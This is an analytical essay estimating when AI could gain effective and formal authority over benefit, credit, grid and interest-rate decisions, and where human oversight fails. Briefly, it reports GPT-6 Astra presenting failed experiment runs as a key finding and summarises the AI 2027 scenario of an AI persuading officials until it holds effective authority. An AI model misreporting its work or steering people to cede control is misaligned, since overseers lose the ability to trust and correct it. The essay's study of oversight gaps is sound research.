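Some critics think the dispute is about what AI will eventually be able to do. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that if AI can do everything people can do, only better, almost by definition no jobs will be left for people. Unger and Narayanan (2026) object in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that total automation is only one direction developers could take, and that they could also build tools that extend what people can do. Neither argument settles how fast AI will spread. Even a model that outperformed every loan officer could approve loans only if a bank let it, and a bank could let a much weaker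 model do so today.

### Use, hours and delegated work

Researchers also disagree about whether current adoption is unusually fast. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that people were adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, says they are adopting it "in the most normal way imaginable". Both can be right, because the answer depends on what researchers count.

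The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* tracks whether Americans use generative AI at all. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* measures firms' AI use with a Census Bureau survey. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) is more relevant to displacement because it surveyed 1,106 employed adults on whether AI now does work that they or their teams used to hand to other people.

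| What the survey counted | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at work or at home | 62% | May 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Firms that use AI in at least one function | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who say AI now handles a task that once went to a coworker or contractor | 20% | July 2026 | Epoch AI |

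AI is spreading quickly if we count everyone who uses it at all. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. If that survey is comparable with the one from May 2026, and if everyone will eventually use AI, the takeover time is about nine years, compared with 12 years for cars replacing horses. The firms in the Census survey expected their adoption rate to rise from 18 to 22 percent within six months, which also implies a takeover time of about nine years. This second estimate is uncertain because it depends on firms' plans for only six months.

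Other surveys show far more adoption by organizations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that 88 percent of surveyed organizations use AI. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* attributes most of the variation between such estimates to differences in whom researchers sample and whether they count firms or workers. In an unweighted count of firms, a global bank and a corner shop each count once. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the Census adoption figure from 18 to 32 percent. Most adopters (57 percent) use AI in no more than three functions.

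The change is much smaller when measured by hours of use. The 2024 survey that found 40 percent of adults using generative AI also implied that they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Evidence from 2026 is sparse. Nielsen's *AI Use in the Real World* cites a survey in which 43 percent of American workers used AI early that year, and scenarica's *Three Years to Everywhere* cites one in which executives averaged 1.5 hours a week. Even if those 43 percent of workers averaged five hours in a 40-hour week, they would be using AI for only about 5 percent of all work hours. Usage data that Google published in 2026 are consistent with this limited use. In the median occupation with any AI use, people used it for 21 percent of tasks, mostly as an assistant.

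Hours of use can understate AI's influence, however. The AI Futures Project points out that a chatbot could have supplied the tariff rates in a single session. A fraud model that blocks thousands of payments a day takes hardly any of its users' time.

Delegation is therefore the most relevant of the three measures. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents most often reported that AI had taken over data analysis (7.1 percent) and reading work documents (5.7 percent) from people. However, AI rarely did a whole task. Among people who design software, 10 percent said AI did all or nearly all of that work, and the share was below 7 percent for each of the other nine tasks in the survey. Workers kept 66 percent of AI outputs with at most minor edits, but left only 6 percent unchanged.

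Those edits don't show who made the decision, because a worker may leave a draft nearly unchanged after checking it carefully or not at all. The survey also covers tasks, many of which involve no decision. An analyst who has AI prepare a chart may still choose the policy. Hospitals can also use AI widely without displacing staff. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models yet has hired 55 percent more radiologists.

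### How well AI does real work

In November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a test of whether AI could do its staff's jobs. Hong graded six models by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and none met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did analyze a data center as well as a contractor.

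One serious mistake can spoil a whole report, so an average of 82 percent doesn't mean that a manager can hand over 82 percent of the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe such a mistake from an October test of earlier models. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

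Small improvements in reliability can therefore make a large difference to whether an employer can delegate a task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. If the model meets each requirement 95 percent of the time, it does the whole task correctly 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per requirement, that rises to 82 percent. Epoch AI had already removed basic chart-making from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. The best score in October was 65 percent, so the gain by November was large if the two rounds are comparable.

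Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a lower standard and got a more favorable result. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's answers to text-based tasks from many occupations. MIT Sloan reports that the answers were minimally sufficient without edits on roughly 50 to 75 percent of the tasks. The success rate fell by only six or seven percentage points when tasks became ten times longer.

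A routine benefit decision probably has more in common with many of those tasks than with designing a research project at Epoch AI. Epoch AI's October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and all came from one employer. The results are good evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers without supervision, but weaker evidence that it can't replace clerks. A 25 to 50 percent failure rate would still be far too high for an agency that wanted to pay pensions without checking the AI's decisions.

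### Which premises still hold

Recent progress has most weakened the premise that organizations must be redesigned before they can use AI. Current AI can read an office's existing letters and use its existing software, so the office can hand decisions over to AI without being redesigned. Large productivity gains probably still require redesign, as they did in factories.

The premise that learning from real use is slow has weakened less. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models that repeatedly played a complex board game showed little sign of learning from experience. But new models can have abilities their predecessors lacked. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. An agency can therefore get a better system by waiting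 for its supplier's next release, even if its current system learns nothing from the agency's cases. Someone will still have to explain the office's unwritten rules to the new model.

Recursive self-improvement could speed up those releases. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected it to begin within two to ten years. Kapoor and his colleagues tested whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced in 2026. That result counts against the claim that AI can already do such research alone, but it is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2030.

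Safety limits on AI use remain strong where a regulator must approve a system or an error could destroy equipment, as in nuclear plants, but they are much weaker in offices. The staff who used ChatGPT to help cancel humanities grants didn't need a safety regulator's approval, and a court intervened only afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of 50 uses came from formal prediction systems, so it would not have included a case like this.

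AI has to be in use before it can affect anyone, but this requirement delays its effects less than it delayed those of electricity. A power company had to run wires to each factory, while an AI supplier can replace the model behind an existing service overnight. Agency staff who already sign drafts written by such a service may find less and less to correct as the model improves. They could then stop reading the drafts closely without the agency buying anything new or changing its rules.

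## Estimating how soon different decisions could pass to AI

Most AI forecasts estimate when AI will be able to do a job, not when institutions will let it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that computer scientists dominate AI forecasting and calls for models of what slows adoption in each sector. A rough model of this kind can estimate when particular decisions could pass to AI. Its inputs are assumptions informed by past transfers of decision-making, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

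### Four conditions and a takeover time

AI can take over a decision only if it is reliable enough, the law permits it to decide, the institution's systems give it the information it needs and a way to act, and the institution accepts the AI. An institution can do this without formally choosing to, as when examiners stop reading the AI drafts they sign.

Let *R*, *L*, *I* and *A* be the years until reliability, law, integration and acceptance are good enough for a tenth of the decisions. If all four advance in parallel, the transfer starts when the slowest one is ready, after

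*S* = max(*R*, *L*, *I*, *A*) years.

If work on each condition begins only when the previous one is met, the waits add up:

*S* = *R* + *L* + *I* + *A*.

If the waits are 4, 5, 2 and 4 years, the transfer starts after 5 years when they run in parallel and after 15 when they run in sequence. Real institutions usually fall in between. For example, lawmakers might wait four years for proof that the AI is reliable and then take five years to change the law, while the agency connects its systems and trains its staff. The transfer would then start after nine years.

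At that point machines make 10 percent of the decisions. If their share then follows the logistic curve towards 100 percent, it reaches 50 percent after a further Δt/2 years (half the takeover time), which is *S* + Δt/2 years from now.

The true ceiling is probably lower. In Sweden, computers completed 88 percent of the decisions that entered automated procedures in 2019, according to Riksrevisionen. A ceiling at that level would delay the halfway point by less than a year if the takeover time were ten years. If the ceiling were below 50 percent, machines would never reach the halfway point.

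### Finland's timetable

We can check these assumptions against a plan published by Finland's social insurance agency, Kela. It had automated about 20 percent of its benefit decisions by early 2026, and a new computer system costing almost €600 million should raise that to about 80 percent, according to a translated news bulletin in Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026). The price is close to the €639 million Kela spent on all its operations in 2024 (Kela, *PricewaterhouseCoopers Business Services Srl (PwC) selected to implement the reform*).

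Kela plans to install the system in stages between 2026 and 2033. In the second half of 2027, the first wider deployment will cover survivors' pensions and allowances for conscripts and people in rehabilitation. Going from 20 to 80 percent in eight years implies a takeover time of about 13 years, which is at the slow end of the range for Swedish parental benefit.

Kela's plan is better evidence about law and integration than about AI. The agency automates a decision only if the law and the known facts settle it, and says it does not use rules based on machine learning to do so. Finnish law also bars full automation of discretionary benefits such as social assistance. If staff began to rely on AI for those claims, the AI could effectively decide them, although the law would still require a person to make the decision.

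### Assumptions for four decisions

The estimates are for rich countries and cover decisions that people still make.

- **Routine benefit claims** are those that reach staff because someone has to read a letter or a medical record. Software already settles many simpler claims.
- **Bank credit limits** are limits for small businesses, since statistical models already help to decide many consumer applications.
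- **Grid dispatch** means the choices that control-room engineers still make, such as how to respond when a line fails. Software already works out the cheapest ordinary dispatch.
- **Interest rates** are the policy rates that central-bank committees set.

AI has effective authority when it controls the outcome in practice. It has formal authority when the law and the institution's rules let its output take effect without a person's approval, even though an official or the institution remains responsible.

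Each cell in the table gives a low, central and high assumption, in years from the end of 2026. The takeover time is the same for both kinds of authority.

| Decision and authority | Reliability | Law | Integration | Acceptance | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims, effective | 1 / 2 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 6 / 10 / 14 |
| Benefit claims, formal | 2 / 4 / 8 | 1 / 5 / 12 | 1 / 2 / 5 | 2 / 4 / 8 | 6 / 10 / 14 |
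| Credit limits, effective | 1 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 5 | 4 / 8 / 12 |
| Credit limits, formal | 1 / 3 / 6 | 0 / 1 / 5 | 0 / 1 / 3 | 2 / 4 / 8 | 4 / 8 / 12 |
| Grid dispatch, effective | 3 / 7 / 15 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 3 / 6 / 12 | 6 / 16 / 30 |
| Grid dispatch, formal | 5 / 12 / 25 | 3 / 10 / 20 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 5 / 10 / 20 | 6 / 16 / 30 |
| Interest rates, effective | 2 / 8 / 20 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 2 | 3 / 10 / 25 | 6 / 20 / 40 |
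| Interest rates, formal | 5 / 15 / 30 | 10 / 30 / never | 0 / 1 / 2 | 8 / 25 / never | 6 / 20 / 40 |

The takeover times for benefits and credit are close to those for Swedish parental benefit and American mortgages. AI can be integrated quickly into benefits work because an agent can use the same screens as a clerk. Banks have even shorter waits because they can test a model on old loans and they compete for customers.

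For grids, reliability is the slowest condition to meet. The decisions engineers still make include how to respond to rare emergencies, which provide little data for testing, and a mistake can black out a city. The estimated takeover times are long because there are few operators and they don't compete with each other. These estimates are little better than guesses, because nobody recorded how long the earlier transfer of dispatch to computers took.

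Interest rates are even harder to test. Suppose a committee chooses well 70 percent of the time and an AI 80 percent. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has eight scheduled meetings a year, so ten years would provide 80 decisions. The standard error of the difference between two independent success rates, each based on 80 decisions, is

√(0.7 × 0.3/80 + 0.8 × 0.2/80) ≈ 0.07.

The true difference of 0.10 is only about one and a half times that, so ten years of results could easily fail to show that the AI was better. Economists would also disagree about which decisions had been right. Automating a central bank's eight decisions a year would save hardly any labor, so the bank would need some other reason to do it. By contrast, Riksrevisionen's *Fastställande av SGI* (2026) reports that Sweden's social insurance agency makes about nine million decisions a year on the income used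 to calculate benefits. A test on 2,000 of those decisions would clearly show a difference of 0.10.

### The resulting dates

If the conditions advance in parallel, AI would hold authority over half of each group of decisions by the end of these years:

| Decision | Effective authority: low / central / high | Formal authority: low / central / high |
|---|---|---|
| Routine benefit claims | 2030 / 2034 / 2039 | 2031 / 2036 / 2045 |
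| Credit limits for small businesses | 2029 / 2032 / 2037 | 2030 / 2034 / 2040 |
| Grid dispatch | 2032 / 2041 / 2056 | 2034 / 2046 / 2066 |
| Interest rates | 2032 / 2046 / 2071 | 2039 / 2066 / never |

For example, the central estimate of the wait for effective authority over benefit claims is three years, the time assumed for acceptance. Adding half of the ten-year takeover time gives eight years, or the end of 2034. The low column combines all the low assumptions, and the high column combines all the high ones. The actual date could fall outside this range, which is not a confidence interval.

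Effective authority can pass to AI before formal authority does because nobody has to approve the transfer. An agency may need a new law, a public explanation and a way to appeal before it can let AI decide claims alone. It needs none of these to give examiners AI drafts, and the AI gains effective authority as examiners check the drafts less. Lawmakers are also likely to require better evidence before they remove the human signature than a busy examiner does before signing.

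Formal transfers also leave better records. Kela tells claimants when a computer has made a decision and how to appeal. Työmarkkinatori's *Instructions and support*, from Finland's public employment service, explains that Finnish law governs how agencies introduce automated decisions and who is officially responsible for them. When an examiner signs decisions without reading them, usually no comparable record exists. A claimant may not even learn who signed, because a law that took effect in stages from January 2026 removes claims specialists' names from Kela's decisions. Kela (2025) links the changes to staff safety and digitalization.

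The gap in the central estimates is only two years for credit limits, because a bank can change much of its lending policy without a new law. The gap is 20 years for interest rates because a central bank's governing law usually gives the decision to a board or committee, though its members may consult any model they like.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table shows how many years the halfway date for benefit claims moves when one input goes from its low to its high value and the others stay at their central values. The last row shows the delay if the conditions have to be met one after another.

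| Input | Effective authority | Formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 2 | 3 |
| Law | 0 | 8 |
| Integration | 2 | 0 |
| Acceptance | 4 | 3 |
| Takeover time | 4 | 4 |
| Sequence instead of parallel | 4 | 10 |

Formal authority over benefits therefore depends most on whether lawmakers and agencies prepare while the AI is still improving or wait for proof. Among the individual waits, the wait for legal change matters most. Effective authority over benefits depends equally on acceptance, the takeover time and the order in which the conditions are met. The takeover time matters most for effective authority over credit limits and grid dispatch, and it ties with acceptance as the most important factor for interest rates.

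Reliability has little effect on the central estimates. If a perfect AI model appeared tomorrow, none of the central dates for effective authority would move by more than a year, because winning acceptance takes almost as long as achieving reliability, or longer. The effect is small partly because the estimates treat the conditions as independent. A perfect model would probably win acceptance and spread faster. If it halved both of those times for benefit claims, AI would have effective authority over half of them by mid-2031 instead of the end of 2034. Much of the disagreement about how soon AI could take over decisions is about how much time better models would save on acceptance and spread.

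### Shocks that break the curve

The logistic curve assumes that conditions change gradually. But a war, a pandemic or a court ruling can remove an obstacle in weeks or create a new one.

War mostly shortens the time spent waiting for legal changes and acceptance. Ukraine, for example, adopted small drones far faster than armies normally adopt weapons. A grid operator under attack might similarly let AI reroute power before engineers had finished testing it, if waiting would prolong a blackout. Governments can also keep emergency arrangements after the emergency ends.

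Staff cuts affect effective authority more than formal authority, because they leave fewer people to check the AI's work. Even if cuts removed the wait for acceptance entirely, the central date for benefits would be only one year earlier, in 2033, because reliability and integration would still take two years. An agency short of staff might also settle for a less reliable system. Kela is planning for such shortages, and its *Background, solutions and data security of the Eepos programme* says the reforms should let the agency perform its core functions with less money and fewer qualified employees.

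A pandemic can increase a government's workload and lead it to relax its rules at the same time. In the United States, new unemployment claims rose from under 300,000 a week to more than 6 million within a month in spring 2020, and New Jersey's governor asked for volunteers who knew the programming language COBOL. The government also relaxed its limits on remote medical appointments for people on Medicare, which rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020, according to the US health department. Video calling already existed, so most of what changed was the rules and people's willingness to use it. A similar surge in benefit claims could lead agencies to move thousands of decisions to AI within weeks.

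New competitors can avoid the wait for integration because they have no old systems. Nubank, a digital bank founded in Brazil in 2013, had 100 million customers by 2024. If such banks took business from older rivals and cut the takeover time for credit limits from eight years to four, the central date for effective authority would move from 2032 to 2030. This shock would not affect many critical institutions, such as tax agencies, because nobody can set up a competitor to them.

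An accident can also stop one company without stopping its industry. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. Waymo, a competitor, continued to expand. An accident at a grid operator would probably have wider effects, because a few regulators oversee the whole industry and could order every operator to stop using AI.

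Courts can also reverse adoption. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to flag possible benefit fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. A ruling that halted AI decisions on benefits for four years would delay the halfway point by four years if adoption then resumed from where it had stopped. But a ruling that only required an official to approve each decision might restore formal authority to people while leaving effective authority with the AI.

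### What published forecasts predict

The main published forecasts are mostly about AI's abilities, its use at work or its effect on the economy. None of them gives a date by which AI will make half of the decisions on benefits or loans.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which it can run businesses as well as a competent chief executive. They gave 47 percent to a moderate scenario, in which AI manages complex business roles and completes programming tasks that would take a person five days. Yet they expected economic growth to stay close to its historical trend. Some cited earlier technologies, such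 as electricity and personal computers, that took decades to raise productivity.

AI could displace human decision-making early even if those economic forecasts are right, because it can take over decisions long before it raises productivity. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists predicted that 59.1 percent of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2030, down from 62.6 percent in 2025.

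The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, accurate forecasters and the public every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence. The survey defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of their field on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039.

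AI could take over routine claims at a benefits agency long before it can outperform lawyers, economists and engineers, because the agency doesn't need a system that capable. The panel may also be too cautious about AI's abilities. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, which measures AI abilities, reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

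The panel's forecast of AI use at work is closer to a measure of displacement. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page, quotes an earlier round in which experts expected generative AI to assist with 4 percent of American work hours in 2025, 8 percent in 2027 and 18 percent in 2030. If AI eventually assists with all work, growth from 4 to 18 percent in five years implies a takeover time of about 13 years and a halfway point around 2035. The halfway point is close to the central date for benefit claims, but hours of AI use are a poor measure of who makes the decisions.

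Some of the panel's numbers are easy to misread. The widely repeated 23 percent for rapid progress by 2030 is the average expert's estimate of the share of panelists who would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for 2030, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The institute originally presented the figure as a probability and corrected its report after readers pointed out the error.

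The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a much faster path. In the scenario, an AI that can do all the programming work of the best engineers appears in March 2027, and one far better than the best people at every mental task follows in December 2027. In the ending where the race continues, the AI still needs permission for high-level decisions in mid-2028, but the authorities "almost always accept its recommendations", so it has effective authority even though people keep formal authority. Military leaders then also set aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop, because they fear Chinese weapons.

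The capability dates in *AI 2027* come partly from quantitative models, but its politics is one detailed story among many possible ones. The team has since lengthened some of its timelines. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has run at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. If the transfer of authority slowed by the same proportion, it would move from mid-2028 to between late 2028 and late 2029. The update's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out delays that governments might impose. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

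Even superintelligence in 2030 would hardly change the central dates for effective authority if the other waits stayed the same. But in *AI 2027* those waits shrink, because the AI is exceptionally useful and good at persuading officials to trust it. If no wait were longer than four years and the takeover time were two years, AI would have effective authority over half of decisions by the end of 2031, even for interest rates, where that is a year before the low estimate.

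A slow scenario by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, assumes the opposite, that integrating AI into complex business processes takes years because of customization, security reviews and staff training. Its AI agents also lose track during long tasks, which is a poor description of the best models in late 2026, but the delays from security reviews and training are still plausible.

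### Signs that the estimates are wrong

Small-business credit limits offer an early test of the low, central and high assumptions because the results soon differ. At the end of 2028, AI would have effective authority over about 25 percent of these limits on the low assumptions, 10 percent on the central ones and 4 percent on the high ones. Banks could measure the actual share with planted errors or a sample of decisions made without AI.

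The estimated dates for benefits decisions would look too late if a large agency found before 2029 that examiners missed most errors planted in AI drafts. They would look too early if examiners in 2032 still caught nearly all such errors and had enough time to read the files. If Kela misses its 2027 deployment date by several years, integration is behind schedule and even rule-based automation is taking longer than planned, though staff could still use AI through the old screens.

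For grids, the low estimate is that AI will effectively make a tenth of the engineers' remaining decisions by the end of 2029. If a large operator let a learned model switch lines without approval before then, that would suggest even this date was too late. If operators in the 2030s still used AI only for forecasts and advice, and engineers often rejected the advice for good reasons, the central estimate would be too early.

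Votes alone won't show whether a central bank's committee or an AI is setting interest rates, since the two may agree because the right choice is obvious. Members could write down their preferred rate before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the bank could publish both after a delay. If members regularly changed their minds to match the AI, and the AI almost never changed its recommendation to match theirs, effective authority would be passing to the AI decades before any legislature considered changing the law.

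## Where oversight fails when people and machines share decisions

On the central estimates, AI would control about half of routine benefit claims by the end of 2034, and people would decide the rest. Agencies would then be in a mixed transition, a period in which people, old systems and AI share the same chain of decisions. Even when each part of the chain does its job well, mistakes can pass through oversight gaps, which are points where nobody has the information, time, skill or power to catch and correct them. Most of the evidence about these gaps comes from medicine, aviation and finance, where investigators record errors in more detail than most benefit offices do.

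### Approval without judgment

Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. The safeguard works only if that person notices when the machine is wrong, and automation bias makes this less likely. People may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow its advice when their own information should make them doubt it.

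Wrong suggestions can make even very experienced radiologists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Real products make far fewer errors, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists are misled at work.

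A machine that fails to flag a problem can also mislead people. In a smaller study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers working alone found a median of 71 percent of the cancers that an AI had missed. When they worked with that AI, the median was 39 percent.

Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. About 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT,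 according to NEJM Clinician. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether physicians without it would have done worse.

Soldiers may be harder to mislead. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice and let them change their answers. The cadets switched to follow an AI's wrong advice in 3.9 percent of the relevant trials, compared with 9.0 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and her colleagues think military training may explain the gap. But people who know the answer are also harder to mislead, and the cadets were better at the task, with 77 percent accuracy in practice rounds against 52 percent for the public.

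The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the result and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that didn't find the bias tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs. Specialists with time to think may therefore be less prone to it, but an examiner with a daily quota has a reason to hurry, as the online workers did. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. British immigration officers face the same incentive, because they must give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation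 but not for accepting one.

Simply telling staff to be more suspicious of machines could lead them to reject correct outputs. In 1988, Kahn and her colleagues recount, the combat system of the American warship USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected this and shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid blame. He would instead require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that its reviewers can catch errors, and the public would review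 that case before the agency could use the algorithm. This would slow adoption, including of tools that make better decisions than overworked staff, but it would put the burden of proof on the agency, which can run the tests.

The best evidence an agency could produce that its oversight works is the share of planted errors its reviewers catch. Planting too many would teach reviewers to distrust a good system, but 200 in 100,000 drafts, or one in 500, would be enough to estimate that share to within about seven percentage points. Reviewers who do badly may need more than training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists other conditions for real oversight, including that reviewers know they may overrule the system, can see its confidence level and don't damage their careers by slowing the work down. An Agriculture Department official said that human review in general was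 unaffordable. An agency that can't afford these conditions should at least stop describing the reviewer's signature as a safeguard.

### Loss of skill

Even a reviewer who spots an error has to know what to do instead. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation makes that harder. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to handle the rest, usually emergencies. But skills fade without use, and people learn how a process behaves by controlling it, so the operator gets the hardest work with the least practice. The paper also cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a screen on which little happened.

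The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced AI that highlights possible growths and used it for some patients but not others. In colonoscopies done without AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the centers introduced it and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after (summarized in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

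Loss of skill may not explain all of that drop. The patients in the two periods differed, for example in the share who were women, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Statistical adjustment can correct only for measured differences. The doctors also found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second, though these numbers are too small to prove much.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting harm to doctors' ability to detect growths after they stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The doctors found growths of at least five millimeters in 29.7 percent of patients before they had the AI and in 30.0 percent after they gave it up. Some of the less experienced doctors examined few patients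 in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The decline in Poland, if it was real, may therefore have been a temporary habit of looking less carefully. That is only partly reassuring, because staff in a mixed transition also switch between cases with AI and cases without it.

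Neither study covers people who never learned to work without a machine's help. Bainbridge worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would lack. If 7 percent of an agency's examiners leave each year and all their replacements start with AI, then after ten years fewer than half of its examiners will have ever done the job without it. According to an essay in Social Europe, institutions won't notice the loss of skill, because they measure output and AI keeps output high. Another prediction in the essay is that the first job cuts will fall on junior staff, whose routine work is how they learn judgment.

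Regular practice is the most direct remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator. If AI makes an examiner three times as fast and she works one day in 20 without it, her output falls by about 3 percent. Her unaided results would also help the agency measure the gap between what staff can do with the system and without it, as the Social Europe essay recommends.

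### Conflicting authority

Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, partly because an air traffic controller and an onboard collision avoidance system gave conflicting instructions, and neither had access to the other's. The controller, in Zurich, was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance technicians had turned off the visual collision warning on his radar and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Germany who saw the danger couldn't reach him. He noticed it 43 seconds before the collision and told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend. About seven seconds later, the airliner's collision avoidance system told them to climb, while the system on a cargo jet told its crew to descend. Both aircraft descended because the Russian crew followed the controller's instruction and the cargo crew followed the system's.

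The controller then repeated his instruction, because his radar didn't show him the machines' advice. International guidance and the Russian airline's own manual didn't make clear to pilots which instruction took priority. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict between instructions, but the international rules hadn't changed by the time of the accident.

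The remedy included a software change as well as the rule that pilots must follow the machine. If one aircraft moves the wrong way, the machine now reverses its advice to the other crew. This matters because some pilots will always break the rule, through confusion or habit.

Giving collision-avoidance systems priority over the air traffic controller makes sense because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate with each other and have fresher data than the controller. It would be a bad general rule, though. When a bank's fraud model blocks a payment, an employee on the phone with the customer may have better information than the model. The bank has to decide in advance whether the employee's decision or the model's stands in each kind of case, and its software should show the model's actions to the employee and feed the employee's actions back to the model.

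### Speed

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell so fast that nobody could have judged in time whether to intervene. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures (75,000 contracts whose value follows the market). The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

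At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Individual shares kept falling for a few minutes, and some sold for a penny. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators put much of the blame on the selling program, though some economists think it mattered less. A British trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day.

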